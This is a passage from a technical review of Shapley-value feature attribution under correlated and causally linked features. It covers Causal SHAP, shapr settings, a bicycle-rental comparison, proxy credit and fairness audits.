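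The researchers counted the groups for 156 public data sets and found that the number was often far below the number of coalitions. When there are too many groups to evaluate, a companion method samples coalitions only from groups it hasn't yet seen. Its error fell to machine precision once it had covered every group, while standard sampling methods were still inexact after twice as many evaluations. The tests assess only the computation. They provide no evidence that the resulting attributions were right, because the researchers learned the graphs from the data and treated them as the truth.

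Neither method saves anything if every feature is a direct input to the model being explained, because no feature can then block all of another's paths to the output. This is usual when a model is explained using all its inputs. The savings are greater when explaining real outcomes, or when explaining a model with few inputs and including the causes of those inputs in the explanation.

### Learning the graph from data

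Analysts who have no causal graph may try to learn one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two established methods for this purpose. The result differs from causal Shapley values, despite the similar name.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, begins by linking every pair of variables. It then removes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or once some of the other variables are known. In the hotel example, temperature and occupancy are independent within each season, so the algorithm removes their link.

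The algorithm then looks for arrows whose direction it can determine from the data. In the earlier diabetes example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, but become dependent given the patient's glucose reading. Only arrows running from both into glucose produce this pattern. The hotel data fit two graphs equally well, one in which season affects both temperature and occupancy, and one in which temperature affects season and season affects occupancy. PC therefore leaves these links without arrowheads, and a person has to rule out the second graph.

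The second method, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow under each way of completing the arrows, which gives a set of possible effects. Causal SHAP averages these, multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, and adds up the products to get the feature's total effect W_i.

The Shapley calculation itself has three steps:

1. Compute each feature's contributions with an interventional value function, drawing the missing features from linear regressions on their direct causes.
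2. Multiply the contributions of feature i by its share of the total causal strength, |W_i| / Σ_j |W_j|.
3. Rescale all the values so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The second step is hard to justify, because the first already accounts for causal effects. For example, if two independent features have a mean of 0 and both the model and the real outcome follow 2 × x1 + x2, the ordinary Shapley values for a case with both features equal to 1 are 2 and 1. The causal strengths are also 2 and 1, so the second step changes the values to 4/3 and 1/3, and rescaling gives 2.4 and 0.6, even though there was no causal problem to correct between independent features.

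Rescaling can reverse the signs. If x1 = 1 and x2 = −3, the ordinary values are 2 and −3, which add up to −1. After the second step they are 4/3 and −1, which add up to 1/3. Restoring the total of −1 means multiplying both by −3, which gives −4 for x1 and 3 for x2. x1 raised the prediction but now appears to have lowered it. The weights also depend on the units of measurement unless the analyst standardises the features first.

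#### Tests of Causal SHAP

Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated data sets. In one, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and increase coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on cancer. They computed the reference values by applying SHAP without coffee.

| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
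| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
| Coffee | – | 0.00 | 1.95 | −0.08 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the reference values of the six methods compared. For most methods, the errors labelled root mean squared errors are sums of squared errors, but this doesn't affect the methods' ranking. In the other data set, diet and sleep affect heart disease through body mass index. Causal SHAP was again closest overall for these two features, although it gave sleep only 2.24 against a reference value of 3.64.

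The reference favours a method that gives coffee drinking zero attribution. Causal SHAP does this because it assigns zero to any feature with no path to the real outcome in the graph, even if the model relies on that feature. The zero is correct as a statement about cancer, but it would give the wrong answer to an auditor who wanted to know whether the model used coffee drinking.

Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest in order of importance and measured how well it predicted, using real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Causal SHAP's order scored 0.859 and 0.627 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The best competitors scored 0.859 and 0.626, and results for a single method varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the differences are too small to show an advantage. Features that predict well also raise the score whether or not they are causes, so the test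 could not have confirmed the learned graphs.

#### What the data cannot verify

The PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause. If the data from the lung cancer simulation did not include smoking, coffee and cancer would still be correlated among people with the same level of stress, so PC would keep a link between them. A regression on coffee and stress would then estimate that each extra unit of coffee raises the risk by about 0.9 units, when the true effect is zero, and nobody could detect the error from the remaining columns.

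PC also assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph rather than two effects that happen to cancel. Parafita and colleagues note that exact cancellation is rare. Near-cancellation is a more practical worry, because a test on a small sample may fail to detect the weak correlation that remains.

Ng and colleagues recovered the correct graphs in simulations with linear relationships, few variables and no hidden causes. They suggest an algorithm that allows for hidden variables as a next step, and propose combining several possible graphs to reflect the uncertainty. For now, a learned graph is best used as a draft for an expert to correct. It can show links that the expert overlooked, and its links without arrowheads are assumptions to test.

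### Altering the graph and recomputing

Few studies measure how much errors in the causal graph distort Shapley values. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to such errors, and Witter and colleagues leave the subject to future work. Michiels and colleagues tested causal integrated gradients, which is not a Shapley method, on real data about cells' response to the immune protein interferon-β. Although they had only an approximate graph, their method was better at ranking the genes that drive the response than two methods that use no graph. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a causal Shapley value might change if one arrow in the graph is wrong.

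Analysts therefore have to test their own graphs, which takes little more than running the calculation several times:

1. Compute the values under the most plausible assumptions.
2. List the doubtful ones, starting with those about strongly correlated features, which usually matter most.
3. Change one assumption at a time. Reverse a doubtful arrow, switch a group's confounding judgement, or merge two groups whose order is uncertain.
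4. Recompute with the same cases, settings and random seed, so that the differences come from the assumptions and not from sampling.
5. Report the main value together with the lowest and highest, and say whether any feature changed sign or rank.

In the shapr package, changing an assumption means editing either the ordered list of feature groups or one true-or-false value. Assumptions that might reinforce each other are worth changing together as well as separately. Three doubtful yes-or-no assumptions give only eight combinations to test.

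The model f = 10 × x1 + 10 × x2, with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and a correlation of 0.8, illustrates such a test. Suppose the analyst's main assumption is that x1 causes x2.

| Assumption | Causal value for x1 | Causal value for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 14 | 16 |
| x1 causes x2, but a hidden cause produces half the correlation | 12 | 18 |
| A hidden cause produces the whole correlation | 10 | 20 |
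| x1 and x2 affect each other | 6 | 24 |
| x2 causes x1 | 2 | 28 |

The analyst should report a value of 14 for x1 with a range of 2 to 14. The conclusion that x2 contributed more holds in every row, but the claim that the two contributed almost equally depends entirely on the first assumption. The data can't identify the case in the second row, so the analyst has to choose how much of the correlation to assign to the hidden cause, but trying several shares is more informative than leaving the possibility out.

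If the features are jointly normal, all five rows fit the data equally well, so collecting more of the same data would not narrow the range, but knowledge from outside the data can. If x1 happened before x2, the last two rows are impossible and the range for x1 shrinks to 10–14. An experiment that set x1 could narrow it further. The range covers only the alternatives the analyst thought of and leaves out estimation error, so it is not a confidence interval.

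Asymmetric values need the same test even for arrows that may have no effect, because of the jump in the XOR example. The adjustable priorities of Lee and colleagues allow a gradual version of this test. An extreme priority can act like an additional arrow, but no choice of priorities removes or reverses an arrow already in the graph, so the analyst has to delete the doubtful arrow before varying the priorities. With f = 10 × x2, varying them moves the asymmetric value of x1 smoothly from 8, when x1 always comes first, to 0, when x2 always does.

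## A worked comparison on bicycle rental data

A small public data set illustrates most of these choices. It contains the number of bicycles rented each day from a sharing scheme in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues used it to compare marginal, asymmetric and causal values. Jullum and colleagues, and also Olsen, later repeated the comparison in shapr.

The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository and cover 731 days. The model is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, trained for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days. It has seven features:

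- trend, the number of days since 1 January 2011
- cosyear and sinyear, the cosine and sine of the position in the year, which together represent the season
- temperature, feeling temperature, wind speed and humidity.

In Olsen's rerun, the model's root mean squared error on held-out days is 769 rentals, compared with an average of about 4,500 rentals a day.

People rent more bicycles in summer, when it is also warmer. We want to know how much of a prediction comes from the season, including its effect on the weather, and how much comes from the temperature itself. The answer depends on how the season affects temperature in the real world as well as on the model, so we need causal Shapley values.

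### The assumptions and their weak points

Heskes and colleagues put trend first in the causal order, the two season variables second and the four weather variables third. They marked the season group as confounded and the weather group as mutually interacting, and assumed all seven features were jointly normal.

| Choice | Reason | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before season | Time comes first | Both are descriptions of the same date |
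| Season before weather | The season affects the weather, not the reverse | Hard to dispute |
| Season variables confounded | The date determines both | Setting one alone gives combinations that no date has |
| Weather variables affect one another | Their exact relations are unknown | Feeling temperature is a result of the others, not a cause |
| Joint normal distribution | Fast, and simple to combine with a causal order | The season variables follow a circle, not a bell curve |

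The first objection is the most serious. The day count fixes the season, because cosyear is cos(2π × trend / 365) and sinyear is the corresponding sine. Suppose an analyst computed asymmetric values with the exact conditional distribution. Trend always comes first, and once it is known, the season variables add no information. Therefore

v(trend) = v(trend, cosyear, sinyear)

and both season variables would get zero. They get credit in the published results only because the normal distribution can't represent this relationship. Over two full years, cosyear has almost no correlation with trend, and jointly normal features with no correlation are independent.

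Whether the season group is treated as confounded makes no difference here, because cosyear and sinyear are uncorrelated. Under the normality assumption, neither setting nor observing one changes the distribution of the other. This explains why Heskes and colleagues found asymmetric conditional and asymmetric causal values almost indistinguishable, so the agreement is not evidence that the results are robust to confounding.

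An analyst could avoid the problem by replacing trend with the year, which does not determine the season, or by treating trend and the season variables as a single feature, the date. The date's total credit does not depend on how the estimator divides it between growth and season.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The two days had similar temperatures, 13 and 13.27 degrees, and similar predictions from the model, 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. However, 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

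| Variant | Explanation of the two days |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Nearly the same for both, with most of the credit going to temperature rather than season |
| Asymmetric | Different, with season getting most of the credit |
| Causal | Different, with both season and temperature getting credit |

Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural, but we can't test that judgement on these two days because nobody knows the correct division. Their chart also includes only cosyear and temperature. Both predictions are more than 1,500 above the average, and other features, such as the upward trend, may account for much of that.

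Olsen also computed ordinary conditional values and found them extremely similar to the causal ones. The two days therefore show the effect of allowing for correlation, but no benefit from knowing the causal direction. The choice of days may partly explain this. Conditional and causal values differ in what a known temperature implies about the season, and 13 degrees implies little because it is only slightly below the average in the data. A very hot or very cold day would have been a better test.

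Olsen's text repeats the original dates and predictions, but the code selects 9 October and trains a new model. The rerun confirms the general pattern but is not an exact replication. The season is also coded differently. Heskes and colleagues describe cosyear as −1 on 1 January, but it is +1 in Olsen's code, so the colours in a plot coloured by cosyear would have the opposite meaning.

### Settings in shapr

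Three arguments of the package's `explain()` function select the variant:

| Variant | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` | Estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | FALSE | NULL | NULL | All |
| Asymmetric conditional | TRUE | Ordered list of groups | NULL | All |
| Causal | FALSE | Ordered list of groups | TRUE or FALSE for each group | Sampling methods |
| Asymmetric causal | TRUE | Ordered list of groups | TRUE or FALSE for each group | Sampling methods |
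| Marginal | FALSE | NULL | TRUE | Independence or Gaussian |

For the bicycle data, the order is `list(1, 2:3, 4:7)` and the confounding setting is `c(FALSE, TRUE, FALSE)`. The numbers refer to the features in the order listed above.

The settings are easy to get wrong. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Jullum and colleagues say a piece of code computes symmetric causal values, but it sets `asymmetric` to TRUE, so it would run without an error and return a different variant.

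The same version gives an example of how the program samples features for causal Shapley values. Suppose sinyear, temperature and humidity are known. The program draws a trend from its overall distribution, then draws cosyear conditional on that trend but not on the known sinyear. It then draws feeling temperature and wind speed conditional on the two drawn values and all three known ones.

The causal order greatly reduces the work for asymmetric values. Seven features have 5,040 orderings, of which 1! × 2! × 4! = 48 are allowed. Of the 128 coalitions, 20 remain:

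- the empty coalition
- trend alone
- trend with one of the two season variables, which gives 2 coalitions
- trend and both season variables with any subset of the weather variables, which gives 16.

Symmetric causal values still use all 128 coalitions.

### The rerun with several estimators

Olsen's results from September 2026 cover 144 held-out days. The sampling methods use 1,000 draws per coalition, and the error measure is again MSE_v, the held-out squared error.

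| Variant | Estimator | Coalitions used | MSE_v | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Random training rows | 46 | 1,390,794 | 9 |
| Conditional | Gaussian | 70 | 1,093,465 | 11 |
| Conditional | Conditional trees | 108 | 1,060,934 | 87 |
| Conditional | Separate XGBoost regressions | 114 | 1,090,931 | 17 |
| Asymmetric conditional | Gaussian | 20 | 338,742 | 4 |
| Asymmetric conditional | Conditional trees | 20 | 282,686 | 17 |
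| Asymmetric conditional | Separate XGBoost regressions | 20 | 321,763 | 4 |
| Causal | Gaussian | 128 | 1,147,000 | 30 |
| Causal | Copula | 46 | 1,164,823 | 31 |

The asymmetric values have much lower errors because every allowed coalition except the empty one includes trend, and most also include the season, so the known features determine more of the prediction. The lower errors therefore don't show that the asymmetric values are better estimates. The causal scores don't measure accuracy either, because MSE_v favours conditional values.

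Only estimators of the same variant can be compared fairly. For ordinary conditional values, the Gaussian score is 3% above that of the conditional trees, well within the reported standard deviations of 60,000 to 70,000. For asymmetric values, the gap is 20%. This is consistent with the problem with trend and season, since trees can capture how season depends on the day count, which a normal distribution can't. Olsen also notes that the Gaussian method gives trend a narrower range of values than the other two methods and makes cosyear more negative. The estimator therefore partly explains the strong emphasis on season in the asymmetric results.

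Marginal sampling is clearly worse at estimating the conditional function. Jullum and colleagues found the same in a run with 20 coalitions, where marginal sampling scored 1,695,928 and conditional trees scored 1,338,159 (lower is better).

Olsen's rerun covers only three causal graphs: the one Heskes and colleagues chose and the two single-group graphs that reproduce marginal and conditional values. Neither the papers nor the rerun includes a graph with a different order or one with only the weather group marked as confounded, though either change would take one line of code.

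#### Values for single days

The table shows the attributions for the first held-out day in each of two published outputs, with standard deviations in brackets where the output includes them for every feature. Jullum and colleagues computed the conditional values with conditional trees and 40 coalitions. Olsen computed the asymmetric causal values with the Gaussian method and 10 of the 20 allowed coalitions. The data splits differ, so the two columns may describe different days in early 2011 and come from different models.

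| Feature | Conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | −2,049 | −1,973 (299) |
| Cosyear | −1,018 | −975 (311) |
| Sinyear | 87 | −335 (251) |
| Temperature | −244 | −37 (66) |
| Feeling temperature | −226 | −20 (55) |
| Wind speed | 211 | 122 (74) |
| Humidity | −435 | 11 (95) |

The conditional values add up to −3,674, which takes the average of 4,537 down to a prediction of about 862 rentals. The two temperature features together get −470 in the conditional column and −58 in the asymmetric one. A shift toward zero is expected, because asymmetric values attribute the effect of normal winter cold to the season.

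These estimates are imprecise. For the second held-out day, the conditional value for temperature is −585 with a standard deviation of 419. When Jullum and colleagues let the program continue, it needed 90 coalitions to meet its convergence criterion. In the April 2025 version, the temperature value for the first day was +237 instead of −244. That run used only 20 coalitions, but its values also add up to a different prediction, 746 rentals, so the model must have changed too.

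The standard deviations can also be too large. For the last held-out day in Olsen's run with 10 coalitions, cosyear has a value of −3,328 and a standard deviation of 1,003. Yet Olsen found only tiny differences between the results from 10 coalitions and those from all 20. A bootstrap based on so few coalitions is unreliable. Using all 20 took 4.3 seconds instead of 2.2, so there was little reason to sample. For symmetric causal values, halving the number of coalitions saved only a quarter of the time.

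Feeling temperature closely follows temperature, and Olsen also explained the two as a single feature. Their separate causal values ranged from about −500 to 500, and the combined value from about −1,000 to 1,000. A reader who saw only the separate values could easily underestimate the importance of heat. Combining them also reduces the number of coalitions to 64, or 12 with the causal order.

Jullum and colleagues used three groups, one for the two temperatures, one for trend and season, and one for humidity and wind. For a day with a prediction of 1,277, the groups' conditional Shapley values were −1,810, −1,928 and +478. These are easier to interpret than the seven separate values because they avoid the doubtful split between trend and season.

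### What to tell the reader

A statement such as "cosyear contributed −975 rentals" is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind the calculation. The table lists these choices, using Olsen's Gaussian run for causal values as an example.

| Information | Entry for the bicycle study |
|---|---|
| Model and starting point | XGBoost with an error of 769 rentals; values measured from the average of the training data |
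| Value function | Causal: known features set by intervention in the world |
| Ordering weights | All 5,040 orderings weighted equally |
| Causal graph | Trend, then season, then weather; season confounded, weather interacting; no hidden causes between groups |
| Doubtful assumptions | Trend determines season; feeling temperature does not affect the other weather variables |
| Estimator | Gaussian, with 1,000 draws per coalition |
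| Estimation error | Conditional MSE_v of 1,093,465, against 1,060,934 for conditional trees |
| Coalitions | All 128, so no error from sampling coalitions |
| Software | Package version, settings and random seed |

The analyst takes the estimation error from the conditional run because the causal score can't measure accuracy. This error covers only how well the distributions fit, so the analyst should also report how much the Shapley values change under other plausible causal graphs.

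The software version matters because updates can change the results. Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian research institute that maintains shapr, recently fixed an error that could make the program ignore the user's limit on coalitions. Analysts should therefore report the number of coalitions the program used as well as the number they requested. The institute has also renamed the Python package from shaprpy to pyshapr.

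## Reading the credit given to correlated proxies

A model can often use one correlated feature in place of another. In the bicycle data, a model could probably predict rentals about as well from feeling temperature as from temperature, and a lender might learn nearly as much from an applicant's spending as from their income. The data contain little evidence about which of two such features should get credit for a prediction, so every Shapley variant uses a rule to split the credit. A reader who doesn't know the rule can mistake its effects for facts about the model or the world.

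### Exact copies

Let the model be f = A × B, where A and B are independent with mean 0. As with x1 × x2 earlier, whichever feature comes second adds the whole output, so each feature's conditional Shapley value is half the output.

Now suppose the data include an exact copy of A, perhaps because two databases stored the same measurement. The predictions don't change, but there are now six orderings, and the output appears as soon as B and either version of A are known:

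| Ordering | Feature that adds the output |
|---|---|
| A, copy, B | B |
| copy, A, B | B |
| A, B, copy | B |
| copy, B, A | B |
| B, A, copy | A |
| B, copy, A | copy |

B now gets two thirds of the output, and each version of A gets one sixth. With nine versions of A, B would get 90%.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general formula. Without the copy, B's value is

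½ × (what B adds when it comes first) + ½ × (what B adds after A)

and with the copy it is

⅓ × (what B adds when it comes first) + ⅔ × (what B adds after A)

A copy can therefore move credit in either direction. In the earlier example, where f = 10 × x2, the feature x2 adds 20 when it comes first and 12 when it comes after its proxy x1. Copying x1 lowers the Shapley value of x2 from 16 to 14.7 and raises the combined value of the two versions of x1 from 4 to 5.3. With many copies, the proxy's total would approach 8, the credit x1 gets when it comes before x2. Including several versions of a proxy makes it look more important, even if the model uses none of them.

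Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers because only one included a redundant feature. Treating the copies as a single player avoids this and restores the one-half values in the example. Adding their separate values doesn't solve the problem, because A and its copy together get only one third.

Marginal values still give B half the output here, but they split the other half between A and its copy according to how the model uses them. Training could just as well have produced copy × B, which makes the same predictions, and A would then get nothing. It could also have produced (3 × A − 2 × copy) × B, for which A gets 1.5 times the output and the copy gets −1 times the output.

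When features are nearly identical, chance events in training often determine which one gets more credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives how unequal the credit becomes for different types of model. In gradient-boosted trees, the feature that the first tree splits on gets more credit than its near-copies by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is about 5, although a corrected formula that fits the experiments better gives a smaller one. A Lasso may drop one feature entirely, whereas random forests tend towards equal credit as the number of trees grows.

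The paper gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP could rank income as the main factor about half the time. United States law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and the reason given could depend on the seed. Averaging the SHAP values over at least 25 models reduces such reversals in the ranking to below 1%, but the average describes the training procedure rather than the model that rejected the applicant.

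With the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues, an analyst can also choose which copy gets the credit by placing it before the other. Kumar and colleagues say that the remaining features then get the values they would have had without the copy. This isn't true in the example if all the allowed orderings have equal weight. Three orderings place A before its copy, and B completes the product in two of them, so B still gets two thirds. To restore the equal split between A and B, the analyst would also have to place the copy after B.

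The table gives each feature's share of the output for f = A × B:

| Method | A | Copy | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Conditional | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| Asymmetric, A before its copy | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Asymmetric, copy before A | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Causal, A causes its copy | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Causal, copy causes A | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ |

Two identical columns fit either causal direction equally well, so the analyst has to choose between the rows by assuming a direction. Outside knowledge can support that assumption, for example if one database is known to import its values from the other.

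### Features that determine one another

Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but a more common problem is a feature that determines another without being identical to it, as a person's age determines their age group. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes a value function that respects rules like this one. Its software looks for rules in the structure of a database, in the query that produced the table and in the data. It then fills in missing features from other rows, as the marginal method does, but allows only combinations that satisfy the rules. If an applicant's age is known to be 35, for example, the missing age group has to be "middle".

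One test of the method used a predictor that returns 1 for people over 50. Its output was made to depend on life stage too, but only for impossible combinations of age and life stage. Marginal sampling produced such combinations for 31.8% of coalitions, compared with 5.1% for ManifoldShap, 4.8% for estimated conditional values and none for RelShap. As the effect of life stage on these combinations increased, the marginal method ranked life stage first more often, while RelShap always ranked age first.

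The test favours RelShap because the predictor behaves abnormally only on impossible feature combinations, which RelShap never evaluates. The result for conditional values reflects estimation error, since the true conditional distribution also excludes these combinations. RelShap's advantage is that it doesn't have to estimate a rule the analyst already knows.

However, knowing the rules does not determine how to divide the credit. If the rule is that A always equals its copy, each determines the other, and RelShap gives the conditional shares of ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔. An optional mode also traces rows back to the original database records. In the paper's small example, only one applicant is 35, so knowing the age also reveals that person's employment and spending. Age then gets credit for identifying the applicant. It would lose that credit if the table included other people of the same age.

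On real data, between 64% and 74% of the coalitions in standard calculations broke at least one rule like the one linking age to life stage. Some of these rules may be accidental, because a small table can make one feature appear to determine another. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules, but treat approved rules as correct and leave a user study to future work.

### A correlated feature that the model ignores

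In the original two-feature example, x1 gets a conditional value of 4 although the model doesn't use it. x1 is informative on its own but unnecessary, unlike a suppressor variable such as breakfast in the glucose example. In tests with a correlation of 0.85, conditional values ranked an unused feature first in over 30% of cases.

Kumar and colleagues note that such credit can show indirect influence, as when a lender's model does not use race but uses neighbourhoods that reveal it.

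*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits each conditional Shapley value into a model part and a dependence part, which avoids having to choose between explaining the model and explaining the data. The model part comes from entering the feature's own value, and the dependence part comes from updating the distribution of the missing features. Heskes and colleagues use the same split to separate direct and indirect effects, but here features are observed instead of set, so no causal knowledge is needed.

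For f = 10 × x2, all 4 points for x1 are dependence and all 16 for x2 are model. A model that uses both features gives a less tidy result. The table is for f = 10 × x1 + 10 × x2, with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and a correlation of 0.8:

| Feature | Marginal value | Conditional value | Model part | Dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

The model part for x1 is only 2, although the marginal value is 10, because it averages the effect of entering x1 over both feature orders. When x1 comes first, it raises the prediction by 10. When x2 is already known to be 2, the expected value of x1 is 1.6, so entering the actual value of 1 lowers the prediction by 6. The name "model part" is therefore slightly misleading, because this number also depends on correlations in the data. A feature the model doesn't use always gets a model part of zero, but a feature it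 does use can also get zero in a particular case, which happens here whenever x1 is 0.4 × x2. An auditor should look at many cases before concluding that the model ignores a feature.

Michiels and colleagues describe two settings for one model, which returns the value of its first feature and ignores the second. In court, the model predicts reoffending, and the features are a previous offence and race. In hospital, it predicts a heart attack, and the features are a high heart rate and obesity. If the two yes-or-no features agree in 70% of cases and both are present, the first gets a model part of 0.4 and the second a dependence part of 0.1. From this split, the defendant can see that the model doesn't use race, and the patient can see that obesity is relevant.

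The numbers do not fully support the hospital explanation. The researchers suggest that losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk, but the dependence part would still be 0.1 if a third condition caused both obesity and the high heart rate. The court explanation is better supported, although the model would still disadvantage a racial group that the police arrest more often for the same behaviour.

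The experiments mainly confirm the definitions. In one, the researchers took a linear model of house prices and replaced the features that lowered the price most with their averages. Marginal values gave the best order when the replacements were ordinary averages, while the model parts did better when the averages were conditional on the unchanged features. Both results follow from the formulas for linear models. Michiels and colleagues say that they relied mostly on theory and their own intuition, and that experts in other fields might not care about the distinction between the two parts.

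### Noisy readings of one hidden cause

Two features may both measure something missing from the data, as two blood tests might measure the same infection. Neither causes the other, and each has its own error. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use this situation to show how the credit each feature gets can differ between good models.

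Suppose the hidden quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and each reading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The readings then have a correlation of 0.99. For a case with readings of 1.0 and 1.1, three models with very similar predictions give these values:

| Model | Prediction | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2.1 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.95 and 1.15 |
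| 2 × x1 | 2.0 | 2.0 and 0 | 0.91 and 1.09 |
| 2 × x2 | 2.2 | 0 and 2.2 | 0.99 and 1.21 |

The marginal values differ as much as the formulas do, while the conditional values barely depend on which formula training happened to produce.

Conditional values are less helpful for deciding which test to keep. Suppose the second test is much worse, with an error as large as the variation in the hidden quantity, and the model estimates that quantity as accurately as possible. The model then gives the first reading about 100 times the weight of the second. If both readings are 1, the estimate is 0.99, and the conditional values are 0.74 and 0.25. The poor test gets a quarter of the credit because it would be useful if the good one were missing, even though it changes the estimate by only 0.0001 once the good result is known.

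*MinShap* (2026) makes this point about feature selection in general and replaces the average over orderings with a calculation aimed at redundancy. This calculation is better suited to dropping features, but exact copies require care. Each copy is redundant as long as the other remains, so removing every redundant feature at once would lose the information they share.

### Explaining groups instead of single features

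If a model relies on ten similar readings that together contribute 10 points, each may get about 1. An unrelated feature that contributes 2 points would then rank above all of them. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that informative features can fall to the bottom of a ranking in this way.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) solves the problem by using groups of features as the players in the usual Shapley formula, so that all of a group's values become known at once. Grouping also reduces computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

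Treating a group of features as one player gives the sum of their separate Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of one function for each group. The copied-feature example meets only the first condition, because A and B are independent but the model multiplies them. This is why adding the copies' conditional values gives a third, while treating the copies as one player gives a half.

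Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, marginal and conditional group values are equal. Filling in a missing group from a random row then produces realistic data, because the group keeps its internal correlations and has none with the known groups. The analyst therefore does not have to choose between explaining the model and explaining the data. Real groups are seldom fully independent, but the two values are still close if the dependence is weak.

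That benefit requires grouping features by dependence. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure dependence in a way that also detects curved relationships, which ordinary correlation can miss. Jullum and colleagues also suggest grouping features by meaning, such as a house's location or its luxury features. Readers can follow these groups more easily, but strong correlations may remain between them. No single grouping is correct, and Jullum and colleagues recommend that analysts try several.

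Grouping features hides how the model uses each one. If a model adds 10 points for one feature and subtracts 10 for its near-copy, the group gets about zero credit. An auditor who grouped sex with marital status and relationship would learn how much credit the three get together, but not whether the model uses sex.

The Owen value, one of several methods that Miroshnikov and colleagues study, is a compromise that keeps the features as separate players but uses only orderings in which the members of a group are consecutive. In the copied-feature example, four orderings remain, and each version of A gets one quarter of the credit while B gets one half. Like asymmetric Shapley values, the Owen value changes the weights on the orderings, but the user has to specify only which features belong together, not which came first.

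### A proxy for a protected attribute

Auditors often want to know whether a model discriminates by sex or race, and a Shapley value of zero for the protected attribute can mislead them. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the census data, then retrained it to suppress its dependence on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. In the retrained network, sex had a marginal value of zero, but its conditional value was similar to its value in the original network.

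The marginal value of zero correctly indicates that the network does not respond to the sex input, but it does not guarantee that the network's decisions no longer vary with sex. The decisions hardly changed, and features such as relationship largely reveal a person's sex. The high agreement also suggests that few of the original network's decisions depended on the sex input, so the experiment does not show how much discrimination a developer could hide.

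The conditional value has the opposite weakness, because it would also be non-zero for a model that considered only relevant qualifications if men and women differed in them. It measures how informative a person's sex is about the predictions, so someone still has to judge whether the reasons for that association are acceptable.

A group's marginal and conditional values can both be zero even when a model treats groups very differently. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State et al., 2023) gives an example in which a feature is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and its square determines a person's group. The model returns the feature and doesn't use the group, so the group's marginal value is zero. Its conditional value is also zero because the average output is 0 in both groups. But a lender that approved everyone with a score above 1.5 would approve half of one group and nobody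 in the other.

Mougan and colleagues instead have the auditor train a second classifier to guess each person's group from the Shapley values of all the other features. If the classifier does better than chance, they conclude that the model treats the groups unequally. The method can detect differences that cancel out in the final prediction, for example if one group gains from its income and loses from its age while the other does the reverse.

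However, the test also picks up differences that many people would consider fair. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value depends only on its coefficient and its distance from the average. If one group has more work experience, the second classifier can detect this even though the model applies the same formula to everyone. The test is best at finding features to investigate further.

### The college-admissions test

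Asymmetric Shapley values let the auditor state which reasons are acceptable. Frye and colleagues use the idea of a resolving variable, which a protected attribute is allowed to influence and which is allowed to influence the decision. In their example, gender is allowed to affect admission through the applicant's choice of department, because some departments are harder to get into, but not in any other way. If department comes before gender in every ordering, gender's Shapley value measures what gender adds once the department is known.

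They created two sets of artificial applicants. In both, 80% of the women applied to the more competitive of two departments and 80% of the men to the other, and test scores had the same distribution for men and women. In the fair data, admission depended only on department and test score, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the unfair data, admission also depended on referrals, which men received twice as often as women and which the recorded data did not include. The rates were 64% and 36%, so the gap in admissions alone would hardly distinguish the two datasets.

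Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each data set, using gender, department and test score as features. When department was placed before gender in the ordering, the global Shapley value of gender vanished for the fair data but not for the unfair data, where gender served as a proxy for the missing referrals. Ordinary conditional values could not distinguish the two data sets, because they also give gender credit for predicting the department.

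Marginal values would probably have passed the same test, since a network trained on the fair data gains little accuracy from gender once it has the department and the score. The ordering is more useful if the model doesn't receive gender but uses a proxy, such as membership of a men's sports club. The marginal value of gender would then be zero, but in the asymmetric calculation gender would still get credit when placed after department, because it helps to predict membership of the club.

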